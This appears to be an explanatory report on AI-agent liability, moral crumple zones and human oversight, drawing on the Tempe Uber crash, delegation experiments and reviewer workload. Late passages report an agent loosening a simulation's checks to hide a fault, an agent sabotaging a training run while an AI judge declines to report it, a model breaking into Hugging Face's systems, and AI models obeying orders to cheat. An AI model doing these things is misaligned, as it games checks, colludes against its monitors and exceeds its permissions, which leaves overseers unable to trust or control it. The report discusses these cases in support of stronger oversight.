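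None of these studies compared a deployer that accepted heavier duties in return for wider permission for its AI with a similar deployer that made no such deal. Utah's prescription pilots involve this kind of deal but lack the comparison, because each company uses a different AI and no company runs the same one under lighter duties.

A proper test would need four groups of deployers, because permission and duties could each change the amount of harm. Suppose a regulator assigned deployers to the groups at random and found these numbers of harmful errors per 10,000 actions:

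| | Existing duties | Heavier duties |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviews each action first | 10 | 8 |
| No prior review | 50 | 20 |

Among deployers without prior review, the heavier duties prevent 60% of harmful errors, so accountability makes them more careful. But deployers that made the full exchange still cause 20 harmful errors, twice as many as the 10 caused by those that kept the old terms. A study that compared only the two groups without prior review would make the exchange look like a safety measure. Whether the extra harm is worth accepting depends on how serious the errors are and how much the deployers save on review.

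Random assignment matters because careful companies might otherwise be more likely to volunteer for heavier duties. The regulator would also need to count errors by auditing a random sample in every group. If it relied on the deployers' own reports, the groups with a duty to report would seem to have more errors just because they disclosed more of them.

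## When does the bargain only move the blame?

Without trial evidence, a regulator has to judge from a deployer's arrangements whether the deployer is taking more care or has only chosen who will take the blame. One bad sign is a named person who answers for failures they can do little to prevent. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. A person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system.

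One of Elish's examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. The operators thought too much water was flowing and shut off emergency pumps, which made the accident worse. But the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water in an important tank, so the operators inferred its level from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also kept the reactor running through weeks of trouble with the pipe that clogged. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming the accident mainly on "human error".

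Certification rules can create a moral crumple zone before anything goes wrong. An aircraft's autopilot meets its standard if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the pilot then fails, the autopilot still counts as having worked correctly. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew mishandled a stall they could have corrected. All 228 people on board died. The pilots made a serious mistake, but two of the three had done most of their flying in aircraft where pilots mainly monitor the automation, and Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up. A company could similarly make an AI agent's supervisor responsible from the moment an alert appears, however many appear at once.

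Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give several patients massive overdoses, and the manufacturer got the blame. The technicians had no way to see the malfunction, and months of inquiries had taken place before the press reported it. Elish studied how the press and the public assign blame, but courts can assign it differently. A few famous accidents also can't show how often operators are blamed.

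### Who answered for the Tempe crash?

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was alone in the car, and her job was to take over if the software failed.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's distraction by her phone. According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), she spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, while a television show streamed on her phone. She looked up about one second before the impact. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment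 in pedestrian death* (2023), her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program on a different phone.

The investigators also found serious faults in how Uber ran its tests:

- **Software.** The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber's software didn't allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk.
- **Braking.** Uber switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.
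- **Staffing.** About five months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one, which let it run more test cars.
- **Supervision.** Cameras recorded the operators, but Uber rarely reviewed the footage. It had still caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules in less than a year, and had dismissed nine of them.

Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. The local prosecutors had worked with Uber before, so they asked another county to decide whether to charge anyone. That county's attorney, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", gave no reasons, and returned the case. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

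Uber did face some consequences. It quickly settled with Herzberg's family, and Arizona's governor suspended the company's permission to test self-driving cars in the state.

Tempe only partly fits Elish's idea. Vasquez could probably have prevented the death by watching the road, so she had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". But Uber had designed that job and removed most of the backups for it. The NTSB also points out that people are very poor at watching for rare failures in an automated system. It seems fair that Vasquez answered for her conduct, but her conviction did not address the other causes.

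The timing also suggests that blaming her did not make Uber more careful. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, almost two years before prosecutors charged Vasquez, it had two people in each car again and a camera system that alerted both the driver and a supervisor when the driver looked away. It had also turned Volvo's emergency braking back on. These changes followed the loss of permission in Arizona, an outside review and meetings with federal investigators. Uber could still have faced criminal charges at that point, and that risk may also have made it more careful.

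### How delegation shifts punishment

In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) measured how much blame people can avoid by letting someone else decide. They put students in Zurich into groups of four to divide 20 points. Each point was worth about $2.40. Player A could choose a fair split, with five points for everyone, or an unfair one that gave nine each to A and B and one each to the other two. A could also hand the choice to B. One of the two players who stood to lose could then pay one point to deduct up to seven points from the others.

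| How the unfair split came about | Average deduction from A | Average deduction from B |
|---|---|---|
| A chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| A delegated and B chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| A delegated to a die, which chose it | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Delegating to B cut A's punishment by more than two-thirds, although A could have chosen the fair split and B could not refuse the task. In a separate version of the game, A could delegate to a die. A lost 4.64 points in that version for choosing the unfair split directly, and delegating to the die cut the punishment by only about a third.

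The players seem to have understood this. When nobody could punish anyone, 17% of the A players delegated, compared with 56% when punishment was possible. Delegating also earned A the most, an average of 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for the unfair one. In a version with ten rounds, delegation rose from 53% in the first half to 66% in the second, and the players who lost out didn't learn to punish A more.

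Even so, when A could delegate, the threat of punishment raised the share of fair splits from 20% to 61%, almost the same as the 63% in groups where A had to decide alone. Moving the blame to B did little damage because B had a real choice, and most B players given the decision chose fairly. A reviewer who must approve an AI's decisions without time to read them could attract the same blame but couldn't improve the results as B did.

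The die is a crude stand-in for an AI agent, since a company can test an agent and change its instructions. But if the comparison holds, a manager who delegates to software alone keeps most of the blame and can shed much more of it by adding a human reviewer. Companies may therefore have a reason to appoint a reviewer even if the reviewer catches no mistakes.

How people judge shared mistakes could make this worse. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues described imaginary crashes in which a person and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. When only one made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether person or machine, but when both did, they blamed the machine less. Tempe was a crash of that kind, with a distracted driver and software that misread what it detected. However, the participants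 judged invented cases, and a court would hear much more evidence.

Delegation can also change what people ask for. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis and colleagues paid people according to the die rolls they reported, so they could earn more by lying. Most were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Cheating rose when they could have a machine report for them without telling it exactly what to do, for example by setting a general goal that favoured profit over accuracy. AI models were far more likely than human agents to obey fully when people gave them written instructions to cheat.

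Giving an agent a vague goal can harm others as well as shift blame. If a manager tells a refund agent to "reduce losses" and it refuses valid claims, customers lose money they are owed, and the manager can later say that nobody ordered the refusals. A regulator could make that denial harder by requiring the deployer to keep a record of the agent's goals and instructions along with its logs.

### Does human oversight make a bad system look acceptable?

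In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that call for people to oversee automated decisions and argued that people generally can't do what these policies expect of them. Requiring oversight then makes a flawed system look acceptable without correcting it, and the agency and its supplier can blame the overseer when the system fails. Green proposes that an agency show evidence that its form of oversight works, and then get public approval, before using the system.

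Some reviewers can prevent harm. A doctor who reads a proposed prescription, has the patient's records and can refuse to sign may well stop a dangerous renewal. In the experiments on automation bias, students who expected to answer for their accuracy also checked more carefully. A reviewer needs enough time, the relevant information and the authority to refuse.

This is a good defence of some human oversight, but a weak defence of a rule that requires only that a human review decisions. A company can satisfy such a rule by giving an employee an "approve" button. Green's demand for evidence is a better standard. A company could meet it by secretly adding 50 wrong decisions to a month's queue, with software that stops them from taking effect, and counting how many its reviewers catch. If they catch 45, their approval is useful evidence that a decision is right. If they catch 10, the company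 should change how they work or treat the agent as unreviewed.

The test should also cover whether reviewers have the authority to refuse a decision. A reviewer who spots an error may still approve the decision if managers complain about every delay. The company could record how often reviewers refuse a decision, how often someone overrules them, and who does so.

### A reviewer with 400 decisions a day

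Suppose one employee must approve 400 of an agent's decisions a day. At 30 seconds each, this takes 3 hours and 20 minutes. If she has six hours a day for this work and investigating a doubtful case takes another ten minutes, she has time to investigate 16.

The table shows what happens as the agent's output grows and her time doesn't.

| Decisions a day | Time for a 30-second look at each | Time left from six hours | Cases she can investigate |
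|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 3 h 20 min | 2 h 40 min | 16 (4%) |
| 600 | 5 h | 1 h | 6 (1%) |
| 720 | 6 h | None | 0 |
| 1,600 | 13 h 20 min | None | 0 |

When output rises 50%, from 400 decisions to 600, the share the reviewer can investigate falls by three-quarters. At 1,600 decisions, she would have 13.5 seconds for each. The company may still describe every decision as "human-approved", and her name would be on four times as many as at 400.

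If 1% of the agent's decisions are wrong, the number of errors that reach her each day rises from 4 to 16, and her chance of catching each one falls. The company saves the salaries of the extra reviewers it would need, and she becomes responsible for more errors.

A more reliable agent would solve only part of this problem. If the error rate fell to 0.25%, the 1,600 decisions would contain the same four errors as before, but she would have to find them among four times as many correct decisions. Research that the NTSB cites shows people are worse at noticing failures in automated systems that rarely fail. Improving the agent could therefore make its reviewer less effective, even as total harm falls.

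A permission can address this by limiting how many decisions each reviewer handles per day. With a limit of 400, the company would need four reviewers for 1,600 daily decisions. If that cost more than the harm it prevented, the company could ask to review a sample instead. Sampling would give the agent more autonomy, but the company would be open about it.

### Turning liability into controls

Making the company liable avoids putting all the blame on a reviewer, but the company still has to do something before the agent acts. DeBardeleben's *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (August 2026) starts from the point that an AI agent has no career or professional standing to lose.

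DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, gives the example of an agent assigned to rescue a failed physics simulation. The agent could loosen the simulation's accuracy requirements so that it finishes, which would hide the fault that made it fail. A scientist considering the same shortcut would know it might damage their career. The laboratory can't rely on that deterrent with an agent, so it needs another way to stop the altered simulation from running.

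DeBardeleben therefore argues that organisations must turn their liability into controls on the agent. In this example, the agent would propose changes in a separate test area, and a reviewer would see both the change and the evidence of what went wrong. Sensitive changes would need approval, and the system would not act if it was unclear whether the agent had permission. The laboratory would also keep a record that the agent couldn't alter and a way to undo each change.

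A second AI that reviews the first may share its faults. DeBardeleben describes a simulation by Anthropic in which an agent sabotaged a training run it objected to. An AI judge that reviewed the agent's record shared the objection and declined to report the sabotage.

He considers the objection that nothing new is needed because society already holds companies responsible for autopilots and medical devices. He partly agrees, and accepts that his controls are mostly ordinary engineering. The paper contains no data on whether they reduce harm. The economic model of liability even predicts that a company facing the full cost of an accident will buy worthwhile controls without being told to.

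The Tempe crash shows why a regulator shouldn't rely on that prediction alone. Uber could have expected to pay if one of its test cars killed someone, yet it removed the second operator and turned off a working braking system. The prospect of liability hadn't made it careful enough. A deployer that offers to accept liability in exchange for more autonomy should also have to say which control would prevent each kind of serious harm, and show that the control works.

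Companies can shift blame to software as well as to employees. DeBardeleben objects to saying that OpenAI's model "went rogue" when it broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. OpenAI had instructed the model to pursue advanced hacking, reduced its refusals and relied on containment that failed. Calling the model rogue draws attention to its character and away from those decisions.

### Signs that care has changed

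A regulator, customer or insurer can look for four signs of whether a deployer has become more careful.

| | Care has probably changed | Mostly the blame has moved |
|---|---|---|
| Power to refuse | The reviewer can stop the agent and sometimes does | The reviewer can only approve, or managers routinely overrule refusals |
| Budgets and permissions | The company spends more on checking or narrows what the agent may do | A contract names a new responsible person, but staffing and limits stay the same |
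| Near misses | Staff report errors they caught in time, and the company fixes the causes | Records contain only accidents, and each inquiry ends with an employee's name |
| Withdrawn permission | Someone has cut the agent's permissions after a failure and restored them only after a fix | Nobody has ever cut them, even when the agent failed its own tests |

Uber's changes after the crash do fairly well on this list. The company paid for a second person in each car and cut its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph. It also let any employee in the division report a safety concern and request that testing stop. A right to request is weaker than a right to refuse, so an inspector would want to know how often employees had made such requests and how managers responded.

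The signs also help when the official explanation is inconclusive. Amazon called its December 2025 interruption "user error", which doesn't show whether the company became more careful. The peer review it then required for production access is better evidence that it did. Utah's relief for named prescribers protects those doctors from becoming a moral crumple zone, but it doesn't show that anyone takes more care over the renewals.

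**Power to refuse.** A low number of refusals is hard to interpret, because the agent may be performing well. The planted errors described above would help, since an outsider would then know how many refusals to expect.

A regulator should record budgets and permissions before the exchange begins. Otherwise, three full-time reviewers may look generous to an inspector who doesn't know the company used to have twelve. The fairest measure is usually reviewing time per decision, adjusted for how serious the decisions are, because total spending can rise while each decision gets less attention.

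Reports of near misses should normally increase when a deployer first takes the duty to report them seriously, so a regulator shouldn't punish the increase. It can compare the reports with an audit. If a random sample suggests that staff catch about 40 serious errors a month but report only five, the reporting system isn't working. The regulator should also check how the deployer responds to reports. If it retrains one clerk after each report and never changes the agent, it is probably treating a fault in the system as a series of personal failings.

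Withdrawn permission can be the most convincing sign that the accountability is real, because withdrawing it usually costs the company money. But a company whose agent has never had a serious failure may have had no reason to withdraw permission, and shouldn't have to invent one. It can instead switch the agent off for a day without warning and have its staff do the work. If they can't, the company will find it very hard to withdraw permission when it needs to, no matter who is responsible under the contract.
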